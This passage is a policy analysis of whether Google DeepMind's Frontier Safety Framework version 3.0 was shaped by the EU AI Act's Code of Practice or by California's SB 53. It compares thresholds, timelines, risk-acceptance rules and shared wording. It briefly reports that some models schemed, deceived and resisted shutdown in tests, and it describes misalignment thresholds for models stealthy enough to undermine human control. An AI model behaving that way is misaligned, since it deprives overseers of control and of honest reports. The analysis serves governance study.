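# Did Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework follow the law?

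## The framework, the European Code and California's law

The Frontier Safety Framework is a public document in which Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, explains how it looks for severe risks in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. It covers harms on the scale of a biological attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Other Google policies cover everyday chatbot problems, such as errors or bias. The company has published four versions of the Framework since May 2024, and its main competitors have similar documents under other names.

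Version 3.0 of the Framework came out on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after European Union duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply and one week before California's governor signed SB 53, a state law on the same subject. Several changes in version 3.0 resemble the European rules. This is regulatory convergence, which here means that a company document comes to resemble legal requirements in wording or substance, whatever the cause. Finding the cause requires knowing how the Framework works, what is in each set of rules, and who published what and when.

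### How a Critical Capability Level works

The Framework rests on thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines a CCL as a capability level at which, without mitigation measures, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set these levels, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause a disaster, then works out the minimum set of capabilities the model would need. For example, a model reaches the CCL for cyber attacks when, compared with a world without generative AI, it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

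No single test can directly show that a model has reached a CCL, so Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close it is. Testers give the model scaffolding, meaning the tools and surrounding software that let it work through long tasks, because outside users will do the same. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, set so that a model reaches it before reaching the CCL. The gap between the two is a safety buffer, which must be wide enough to cover any progress the model makes before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the threshold.

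In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.0 has no fixed interval. Under it, the company assesses risk for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and again when a later version shows meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance.

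A model that trips an alert threshold has not necessarily reached the CCL. The alert sets off a closer analysis, with outside experts where needed, and that analysis feeds a response plan. If the model turns out to be a long way from the CCL, the plan may consist of little more than extra testing. Otherwise it will mostly consist of mitigations, which come in two kinds:

- Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and then run without the developer's safeguards. Google DeepMind grades them on a scale borrowed from RAND, an American research organisation.
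- Deployment mitigations include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and verifying users. Staff must defend their adequacy in a safety case, an assessable argument that the company has reduced the model's severe risks to an appropriate level. A governance body reviews the argument before release.

Version 3.0 contains seven CCLs. Three concern the misuse of a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats, for cyber attacks, and for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind recommends security level 2 for each. Two concern machine learning research and development. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the higher one when it could do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind recommends security levels 3 and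 4 for these, respectively. The last two concern misalignment, the possibility that a model acts against its operators' intentions. They describe a model that is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that the company could no longer rule out that it would undermine human control. Google DeepMind calls these two illustrative and attaches no security level to them.

For the research CCLs, unlike the others, Google DeepMind may judge how close it is by how much its own work has accelerated, as well as by test results. It may do this because it does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does.

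### What version 3.0 changed

The company's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), grouped the changes under three headings: manipulation, misalignment and the risk assessment process. A comparison with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) gives a fuller list.

| Subject | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
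|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | No CCL | One CCL, marked exploratory |
| Machine learning R&D | One of three misuse domains | A category of its own, covering misuse and misalignment |
| Misalignment | A section on "deceptive alignment" with two CCLs | The same two CCLs under the broader name, marked illustrative |
| Safety case review | Before general availability | Before external deployment; for machine learning R&D CCLs, also before large internal deployments |
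| Risk acceptance | No summary of criteria | Explicit criteria for every category except misalignment |
| Cyber attacks | Two CCLs | One CCL |
| Revising the Framework | "As appropriate" | At least once a year |

Some of these changes do not make the Framework stricter or more precise. Version 3.0 removes two figures that were in version 2.0, where the cyber uplift CCL referred to cutting an attacker's costs by an order of magnitude or more, and the lower research CCL gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as its example. It also removes a sentence saying that a response plan might put deployment or further development on hold until adequate mitigations were ready. The acceptance criteria now serve that purpose. Flynn and colleagues describe the new CCL definitions as sharper, and meant to single out the threats that warrant the most rigorous treatment. Anyone who uses the law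 to explain the revision has to account for these changes as well as the additions.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, enacted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the providers of models "with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, a developer that places a model on the EU market. Systemic risk is large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 55 lists the duties. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, summarises them as four:

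- evaluating models in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks
- assessing and mitigating possible systemic risks
- tracking and reporting serious incidents
- securing the models, both against cyber attack and physically

These duties have been binding since 2 August 2025. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, the European Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall were to start on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. So when version 3.0 appeared, Google already owed these duties for any new model of this class that it released in Europe, but the Commission would not be able to act on a breach for most of a year.

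Article 55 is short, and as CSET points out, the Act doesn't make clear what assessing and mitigating systemic risks means in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to fill that gap. It was written by independent experts appointed by the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Only the safety and security chapter, one of three, deals with systemic risk, and "the Code" below means that chapter.

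The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance with the Act, and offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the Code creates no legally binding obligations of its own. A company that doesn't sign, as Meta said it wouldn't, must still meet every obligation in Article 55 and prove compliance some other way.

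Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the Code, and MLex reported in *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) that it would do so without opting out of any measure. In Euronews, Kroet (2025) quoted Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, who feared that the Act and the Code would slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe.

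Signatories must look for systemic risks of any kind, but there are four that they must always assess. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls these the specified systemic risks:

- **CBRN:** a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by lowering the barriers for malicious actors.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
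- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at decision-makers with high stakes in their hands.

Version 2.0 of the Framework had CCLs for CBRN and cyber attacks, and its section on deceptive alignment covered part of what the Code calls loss of control. It had nothing on manipulation. Version 3.0 addresses all four risks, though in very different ways.

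The Code also requires a framework, which is not among the four duties in Article 55. Under the Code's first commitment, signatories adopt a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework. In it they must explain when they will run lighter evaluations during a model's life, how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which mitigations each level of risk requires. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, they define systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels based on model capabilities and so closely resemble CCLs. They must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far, assign responsibilities within the company, and describe how they will keep the document up to date. The framework has to be final at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. After that, signatories reassess it every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it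 has become inadequate or that they are not following it.

All this is meant for the AI Office, which receives an unredacted copy within five business days. CSET criticises the Code for requiring signatories to give the public only summaries, and only under limited conditions. The Framework on Google DeepMind's website may therefore differ from the document Google must give the AI Office, and anything missing from the public text may or may not be missing from the AI Office's copy.

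### SB 53

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a statute, so the developers it covers must comply whether or not they sign anything. It centres on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds. Like the Code, it calls for a written framework, but it requires large developers to publish theirs. It took effect in January 2026, so it bound nobody when version 3.0 appeared in September 2025, although the legislature had passed the bill earlier that month and its text was public. A developer may well try to satisfy both regimes with a single document. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, drafted an example of such a document for a hypothetical developer.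 Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code, and secondarily on SB 53 and on elements common to developers' existing policies.

### The order of events

The dates of the Framework's versions below are those that Google DeepMind gives on its safety page.

| Date | Google | Lawmakers and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Framework version 1.0 | |
| 14 November 2024 | | First draft of the Code |
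| 19 December 2024 | | Second draft of the Code |
| 4 February 2025 | Framework version 2.0 | |
| 11 March 2025 | | Third draft of the Code |
| 10 July 2025 | | Final text of the Code |
| 30 July 2025 | Announcement that Google will sign the Code | |
| 2 August 2025 | | Article 55 duties start to apply |
| Mid-September 2025 | | California's legislature passes SB 53 |
| 22 September 2025 | Framework version 3.0 | |
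| 29 September 2025 | | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
| 17 April 2026 | Framework version 3.1 | |
| 2 August 2026 | | Commission's enforcement powers start |

Comparing version 3.0 of the framework with version 2.0 may miss some of the law's influence. The third draft of the Code, which opened the last round of drafting (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), and the final text both appeared between the two versions. But when Google DeepMind published version 2.0, the first draft had been public for almost twelve weeks, and it already contained a taxonomy of systemic risks and methods for assessing them (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Anything that version 2.0 shares with the Code might therefore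 have come from the drafts.

It might also have gone the other way, from model providers to the Code. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) records that the experts received 354 written comments on their first draft and heard from model providers in dedicated workshops before they issued the second. More workshops with providers were due in January 2025, just before version 2.0 of the framework came out.

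Version 1.0 is therefore the only version that the Code could not have influenced, since it came out six months before the Code's first draft. It already included capability thresholds, early warning evaluations and a safety buffer, so Google DeepMind cannot have taken them from the Code. Its four risk domains were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D. Google DeepMind named misaligned AI and chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as possible additions, and it took up both in version 2.0. It did not name manipulation as a possible addition.

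## Three explanations of the September 2025 changes

Google DeepMind may have revised the Framework because it needed something to show the AI Office (the compliance account), because its own research had advanced (the research account), or because it and the regulators had been reading the same documents (the shared-sources account). People close to the subject hold or imply each account.

### Writing for the AI Office

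Once Google had announced that it would sign the Code, it needed a framework that met the Code's requirements. Under the European Commission's final text, a signatory must finalize its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk. Version 2.0 would not have met the requirements because it had no CCL for manipulation, no summary of acceptance criteria and no yearly review. Google DeepMind added all three within eight weeks of the announcement. Google DeepMind could have left version 2.0 on its website and written a separate framework for the Commission, but then it would have had to keep two documents consistent.

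In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos describes the incentive as a "presumption of conformity": regulators assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. He thinks the same incentive brought most firms into earlier EU codes, such as the one on disinformation. Fines for violations can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Papadatos somewhat overstates the protection. Under the Code's final text, which Zacherl (2025), one of its vice-chairs, reproduces in *Code of Practice*, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

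Siméon Campos, who founded the risk management organisation SaferAI, expected the Code to change what companies wrote. In his experience, they had been "cherry picking" which risks to cover. He thought DeepMind might be the only one that covered all the usual risks, but wasn't sure. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published five weeks before version 3.0, Campos (2025) guessed that companies would have to fulfil about 75% of the commitments by mid-2026.

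Papadatos and Campos were predicting what companies in general would do. The nearest thing to an observation about Google concerns the next version of the Framework. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, found that the new layout makes it easier to understand how Google "operationalizes some of its regulatory obligations". The researcher's example is the rule on when to reassess a new model version, and version 3.0 already had a similar rule. The researcher also points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate frameworks for their obligations under SB 53 and the EU rules, while Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have done so. If Google has only one framework, it has to use that framework for regulators too.

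This is evidence about what the document is useful for, which is weaker than evidence about why Google DeepMind changed it. A framework can help a company meet its obligations even if its staff wrote it for entirely different reasons. Some of these observers were also close to the Code. Papadatos gave feedback on it, and the GovAI researcher thanks Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair, for comments on the post. They know the Code well and may be more likely than others to see its influence.

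### The company's own research

The research account is Google DeepMind's own explanation of the changes. Flynn and colleagues write that the manipulation CCL builds on the company's research to identify and evaluate the mechanisms by which generative AI manipulates people. For the revision as a whole, they credit lessons from applying earlier versions, work with experts in industry, academia and government, and evolving best practice, without naming any law.

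Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) gave a similar explanation. It attributed the revision to new threats, noting that some recent models had schemed and deceived in test scenarios. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for manipulation, including studies with human participants.

The best support for this account comes from parts of version 3.0 that do little for compliance. Google DeepMind calls severe-risk research on manipulation "nascent" and sets no acceptance criteria for its misalignment CCLs. A company following the Code's list would have been less likely to omit those criteria, since misalignment is a large part of what the Code calls loss of control. Version 3.0 also requires safety cases for some large internal deployments, whereas Papadatos, writing in AI Frontiers, reads the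 Act as excluding models that a company uses only for its own research. If he is right, Google DeepMind went further than the Code required.

That the announcement doesn't mention the law is much weaker evidence that the law didn't prompt the changes. Google had complained in July that the Act and the Code might slow down AI in Europe, so it was unlikely to credit them in September for improving its safety policy. The announcement also refers to operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" a model, which is very close to the Code's definition of loss of control.

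The Code requires signatories to include a changelog with every update, describing how and why they changed their framework. The published version 3.0 lists only the dates of earlier versions, but the AI Office may have a fuller explanation of Google's reasons.

### Sources in common

The shared-sources explanation is that the Framework resembles the Code because the Code's drafters started from company frameworks and both sides kept consulting the same few organisations. This is plausible given how the Code came about.

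Drafting of the code began in October 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The AI Office picked thirteen chairs and vice-chairs with no financial interests in the matter. Nine of them worked on the safety chapter, under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. The opening consultation received 427 submissions. Campos counts more than ten workshops with model providers and says all the Western frontier developers took part in the process, along with METR and RAND. He adds that few people know about risk management for frontier AI.

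The drafters became more explicit about drawing on industry as the work went on. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) credits the research literature, international approaches, earlier EU codes and the experience of working group members. A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added "industry best practice" and the expertise of providers.

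The drafts contain more specific signs of borrowing:

- The first draft required tiers of severity for each source of risk, and the drafters asked respondents whether there was "already a nascent standard" for them.
- It gave every fourfold increase in effective compute as an example of when to collect evidence during training. Google DeepMind had used the same yardstick, with a sixfold increase, in version 1.0 six months earlier.
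- In the second draft, one consideration in choosing systemic risks was "established practice", meaning that providers, scientists or others had already shown that they could assess aspects of the risk.
- The second draft also told signatories to improve their frameworks by taking account of other companies' published ones. A company that copied a good idea from a rival would therefore have been doing what the drafters asked.

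Google also commented on the Code directly, as it confirmed in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). It judged that the final version came closer to Europe's economic goals than the Code had at the start, but did not specify which passages it had asked the drafters to change. Its remaining worries were about copyright, slow approvals and trade secrets, so they don't show what it thought of the risk tiers or the list of systemic risks.

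Outside influence on the Framework is easier to document. In a footnote to version 3.0, Google DeepMind links to parts of the wider discussion that informed the Framework: Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, METR's material on company frameworks, technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry association), and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which describes nine processes for companies' safety policies. The Code isn't on the list. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added the framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, but still didn't add the Code.

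METR took part in drafting the Code and had also compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By 13 August 2025 it had combined that comparison with the Code in an edition of its example framework, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025). An earlier edition used the third draft of the Code. Anyone at Google DeepMind who consulted METR's templates that summer would have picked up the Code's structure without reading the Code, but it is unknown whether anyone did.

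This account works best for the parts that go back to version 1.0, but a common origin for those parts doesn't explain what changed in September 2025. One of the changes concerned manipulation, where company practice offered little to draw on. Papadatos observed in July 2025 that no company's framework fully covered all four of the Code's specified risks, and that Anthropic's didn't address manipulation at all. Axios noted that OpenAI had removed persuasion from its risk categories earlier that year.

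In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the Code's safety measures with what companies were already doing and listed the measures for which they found fewer than three relevant quotations. If version 3.0 adopts a measure from that list, common practice is a poor explanation for the change.

### What each account predicts

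All three accounts predict that version 3.0 will look something like the Code, so a general likeness is not evidence for one over another. For example, each can explain the promise to revise the Framework at least once a year. The Code requires a yearly assessment, METR found that periodic updating was a common element of company policies, and a company led by its research would want to revise the document as it learned more. If a reader starts with equal confidence in the three accounts, and each makes such a promise 90% likely, the reader should still give each account a probability of one third after finding the promise.

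An unusual phrase from the Code would better distinguish the three accounts. Suppose the chance of finding it in version 3.0 is 40% if Google DeepMind was writing for compliance, 2% if it was following its own research, and 8% if it was drawing on shared sources. Finding the phrase would then raise the probability of the compliance account from one third to 80%. These figures are invented, but they show why evidence is more useful when it is much more likely under one account than under the others.

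| Evidence | Compliance | Research | Shared sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Phrases that began in the Code or the Act, including legal terms | Google DeepMind's own technical vocabulary | Phrases that also occur in older company or government documents |
| Order of events | Changes follow the final Code and the decision to sign | Changes follow finished studies and tests, whatever the legal calendar | Ideas circulate among companies or governments before they reach the Code |
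| Omissions | Few gaps in what the Code requires, unless the AI Office has a fuller copy | Gaps where the science is immature | Gaps where the Code went beyond existing practice |
| California | Little trace of SB 53 in September 2025, more once it takes effect | No trace of SB 53 at any date | Overlap with SB 53 only on points that companies already covered |
| Rival developers | Signatories make similar changes at about the same time; Meta, which didn't sign, does not | Rivals change different things at different times | Rivals converge, Meta included |

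Version 2.0 partly tests the predictions about the order of events. The first draft of the Code listed persuasion and manipulation among six types of systemic risk, but Google DeepMind still left the subject out of version 2.0. The compliance account explains this easily, since drafts bind nobody. The research account can explain it if the evaluations weren't ready. The shared-sources account explains it less easily, because the idea was already in circulation and something else must have delayed it until September.

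The drafters were also revising their list of risks. In the second draft they moved automated AI research under "loss of human oversight", and by the final text they had dropped large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess. A company that waited for the final text before adding a risk avoided working on one that the drafters might drop.

Omissions are also hard to interpret, because the AI Office has its own copy. The two deleted figures are a little more informative. Without them, two of the CCLs are harder to measure, which fits poorly with the compliance explanation because the Code calls for measurable tiers.

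Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) compares the Code with the frameworks of two rivals, OpenAI (April 2025) and Anthropic (May 2025). Both companies signed the Code, but their frameworks predate its final version. A reader going by these dates alone would miss the separate compliance documents that both companies published later, and could wrongly conclude that signing had made no difference to them.

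Each explanation can also be true of a different change. Google DeepMind could have taken the yearly review from the Code, the rule on internal deployments from its own work on misalignment, and its general approach to mitigations from the same reports as everyone else. A single change can also have two causes. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers may have been preparing a manipulation threshold for a year, and the Code may have affected only the deadline for publishing it.

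## Risk acceptance rules and wording shared with the Code

Section 1.6 of version 3.0 contains the risk acceptance criteria that Google DeepMind added in September 2025. The Code requires signatories to write down such criteria, so the addition may reflect its influence. Version 3.0 also shares many phrases with the Code, some word for word, which is a second kind of evidence.

### The rules in section 1.6

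Under section 1.6, whether Google DeepMind accepts a model's severe risk depends on which CCLs the model has reached. If it has reached none, the company may keep developing and deploying it. A model below every CCL should lack something it would need to cause severe harm in any of the ways the company has foreseen. The rule's reliability therefore depends on the quality of the company's list of those ways and on its testers' ability to draw out everything the model can do. According to a footnote, a model below every CCL still gets safeguards against other risks.

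A model that has reached a misuse CCL (for CBRN, cyber attacks or manipulation) has to pass two tests. The first is that deployment mitigations, such as refusal training and monitoring, must have brought the risk of severe harm to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk". To judge this, Google DeepMind considers how far the mitigations have reduced the risk, how widely it will release the model, what other publicly available models can do and how well protected they are, and how often and how badly people have caused related harm before. A model has to pass this test only before external deployment, so the company may keep developing a model that fails it.

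The second test is whether the model's weights are secure enough. They pass if they have the security level that Google DeepMind recommends for the CCL. If they don't, the company may still judge their security adequate for another reason, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models, or because the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

The rule for the machine learning R&D CCLs has the same two tests, but the first differs in two ways. It also applies before large internal deployments, because a model that speeds up AI research could do severe harm without leaving the company. Its list of considerations includes evidence of how the model tends to behave (its propensities) instead of rival models.

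The misalignment CCLs, being only illustrative, have no criteria. The Code makes no such exception for loss of control, where signatories must define tiers.

These rules are looser than they first appear. Google DeepMind introduces the tests for misuse and for machine learning R&D with the words "if, for example", so it could accept a model's risk on grounds it does not list. The first test is also partly circular, because the company decides whether the risk is at an appropriate level partly by considering whether mitigations have reduced it to "an acceptable level". Section 2.1.2 is slightly more concrete. Under it, the company might rely on tests showing that a model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards) well enough to make the risk substantially lower than it would be without mitigations. But the company never puts a number on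 "acceptable" or "substantially". METR, in its example framework of August 2025, pointed developers to a much more precise kind of rule, such as a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

Google DeepMind acknowledges some of this in a note at the end of section 1.6, where it says that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" and that mitigations should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

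### The same decision under the Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) devotes the fourth of its ten commitments to this decision. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set criteria for each systemic risk by defining tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, signatories may use another kind of criterion, except for the four specified risks. They must then describe how they will use the tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and justify why this method works. They must do the same for all the risks taken together, which section 1.6 doesn't do.

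The Code lets each signatory set and defend its own limit on acceptable risk, so a document as flexible as section 1.6 could in principle be enough. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was a little stricter. It would have required signatories to compare their results with "pre-defined" acceptance criteria. METR noted the removal of that requirement from the final text. Google DeepMind's "if, for example" wording would have been harder to reconcile with the draft.

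Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they apply their criteria. Samwald and colleagues want it to allow for three kinds of uncertainty, and version 3.0 has something for each:

- **Changes in the source of the risk**, such as a model gaining capabilities after its assessment. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds deal with this, since a model should reach them well before it reaches a CCL.
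- **Weak assessments**, such as tests that fail to bring out what a model can do. Google DeepMind gives models scaffolding during tests and accepts that it needs to be conservative, because outsiders may put more effort into eliciting capabilities than its own testers do.
- **Mitigations that stop working.** Google DeepMind's safety cases may take into account how likely this is and what would follow.

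The Code makes the margin part of the acceptance decision, while Google DeepMind builds its allowances into the tests and the safety case. Section 1.6 adds no further margin, so a model just below a CCL gets the same verdict as one far below it.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations and repeat the assessment. Section 1.6 likewise lets the company go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. But for a model past a misuse CCL, the only condition on further development is the security of the weights. That may well satisfy the Code, since outsiders can hardly misuse a model they can neither reach nor steal. Google would have to make that argument to the AI Office, because Measure 4.2 covers development as well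 as release.

### What rival models already make possible

The allowance for rival models draws less on the Code than any other part of section 1.6. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little "marginal risk" when comparable public models are poorly protected.

Suppose the yearly chance of a severe cyber attack is 1% before any highly capable model is public, and 5% once one company has released such a model with weak safeguards. A second, equally dangerous model of the same kind might raise the chance to 5.2%. The first release added four percentage points and the second only 0.2. These invented figures show how much the order of release matters under this rule.

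The case for the rule is that strict safeguards on one model inconvenience legitimate users but achieve little if an attacker can use another model. Google DeepMind makes a related point in the overview of version 3.0, where it says that some mitigations protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones.

But if every developer applied the rule, the least careful company would set the standard. The rule also assumes that rival models are substitutes for each other. METR notes in its template that attackers may split a task into harmless-looking pieces across several models. A second model could then add more risk than the rule implies. A rival may also improve its safeguards or withdraw its model later, leaving Google's as the easy option for attackers. Google DeepMind says it may update its safety cases after release if monitoring shows the need, but this would help only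 if staff also monitored rivals.

The Code also lets signatories compare their models with others, but more narrowly than Google DeepMind's framework does. It exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download (Samwald et al.). As with Google DeepMind's rule, the reasoning is that a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But the exemption doesn't cover safety mitigations, and a rival model that users can reach only through its developer's servers doesn't count as a comparison.

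Signatories may also do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards, which it won't for most rival models. Google DeepMind, by contrast, allows itself some relief when a comparable model is poorly protected rather than safe.

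Measure 4.1 does not expressly forbid Google DeepMind's approach. Signatories are meant to look at other models on the market when they gather background information, and they write their own acceptance criteria. But they must show that the risk "stemming from the model" is acceptable, and the AI Office could reasonably object that a rival's carelessness does not reduce that risk.

### Phrases in common

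The table below compares wording from Google DeepMind's version 3.0 with the final Code by Samwald and colleagues, METR's template of 13 August 2025, and the commitments in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A dash means the document has no similar phrase.

| Version 3.0 | Final Code (July 2025) | METR's template (August 2025) | Third draft, commitments (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
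| Mitigations "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" (2.1.2, 3.1.2) | Same words (Measure 4.1, Appendix 3.3) | Same words | — |
| "capability improvements after the risk assessment" (2.1.2, 3.1.2) | "capability improvements after the time of assessment" (Measure 4.1) | "post-evaluation capability improvements" | — |
| Adequacy of the Framework or "our adherence to it" has been "materially undermined" (5.1) | "their adherence thereto has been or will be materially undermined" (Measure 1.3) | "our adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined" | "assessing the adequacy of their Framework" |
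| No repeat where an assessment is "still appropriate" (1.3) | No duplication of assessments that are "still appropriate" (Measure 1.2) | — | — |
| "justification for why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable" (1.3) | Same words, with "systemic risks" (Measure 7.6) | "justification for why the systemic risks posed by the model are acceptable" | "justifications of decisions" to release a model |
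| "Acceptance determination" (1.3) | "Systemic risk acceptance determination" (Commitment 4) | "Risk acceptance determination" | "Systemic risk acceptance determination" |
| "post-market monitoring" (1.3, 2.1.2, 3.1.2) | Same words (Measure 3.5) | Same words | — |
| "model independent information" (1.3) | "model-independent information" (Measure 3.1) | "model-independent information" | "model-independent information" |
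| "external actors, including governments" (1.3) | Same words (Measure 1.1) | "external actors besides evaluators, like governments" | — |
| "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters" (2.1.1) | Same words (heading of Appendix 4.3) | "Interface-access security mitigations" | "unauthorised access to unreleased model weights" |
| "high-impact capabilities" (overview, 1.1) | Same words, from the AI Act (Appendix 1) | "advanced capabilities" | — |
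| "systemic risk" (5.1 only) | Throughout | Throughout | Throughout |

A phrase that the last column marks as missing from the third draft's commitments may still have been public in March 2025, because the drafters put the detailed measures in separate documents. The table also doesn't show which phrases Google DeepMind had already used in versions 1.0 and 2.0. A phrase in version 2.0, which came out in February 2025, can't have come from the final Code, but it might have come from one of the first two drafts.

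The history of the yearly review is clearer, since version 3.0 introduced it. Section 5.1 also calls for an earlier update if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, has been materially undermined. The Code's Measure 1.3 has the same two triggers. The Code's review covers whether the framework is appropriate for systemic risks and then whether the company has followed it, and section 5.1 has both parts in the same order.

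Section 5.1 is also the only place in version 3.0 that uses the term "systemic risk". Everywhere else, Google DeepMind writes of "severe" risk. Whoever adapted the Code's text may have replaced its main legal term and missed this instance, or Google DeepMind may have kept the term on purpose to make clear that its yearly review was the one required by Measure 1.3. Either explanation would mean that the passage came from the Code or from something based on it.

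The phrase "post-market monitoring" is similarly out of place. European product law and the Code are about placing things on a market, whereas Google DeepMind writes about "deployment". In sections 2.1.2 and 3.1.2, under the heading "Post-deployment processes", the company says it may update safety cases in response to "post-market monitoring". The word "market" occurs in version 3.0 only in this phrase.

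### One sentence in full

The most telling match is in section 1.3, where Google DeepMind explains why it reassesses a model when a later version is much more capable. It says a material change in capabilities may have altered the model's risk profile or "materially undermined" the "justification for why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable".

In the Code, this phrase belongs to a procedure with several steps:

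1. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, which contains a detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable (Measure 7.2).
2. The report also lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.
3. The signatory updates the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined" (Measure 7.6). One of the examples is a material change in the model's capabilities.
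4. The same event obliges the signatory to repeat the full risk assessment (Measure 1.2). If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, it has to finish before releasing the change.

In the Code, "the justification" is a specific text that the AI Office has on file. In version 3.0, it is unclear what the word refers to, and Google DeepMind doesn't use it anywhere else in the document. The nearest equivalent is a safety case, but the company writes safety cases only for models that have reached a CCL, whereas the sentence applies to every frontier model it deploys. The phrase makes better sense in the Code than in the Framework, as one would expect if Google DeepMind had taken it from the Code.

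Apart from a cross-reference, the only difference in wording over some sixteen words is that Google DeepMind leaves out "systemic". In both documents, an undermined justification is a reason to assess the model again.

Google DeepMind seems to have used the Code's reasoning to support a narrower rule. The company stops reassessing a model once it has retired that model or deployed a more capable one. The Code excuses signatories from six-monthly updates for models that are no longer among their most capable, but they must still respond if something undermines their justification for accepting a model's risks. The Code's examples of what could do so also include serious incidents and new uses of the model, neither of which leads to a reassessment under section 1.3 of Google DeepMind's framework.

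The phrase can be traced only partway back. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test at fixed intervals, so it did not need to explain what counts as a material change. The third draft's commitments express the same idea as "justifications of decisions" to release a model.

### Could the wording have come through METR?

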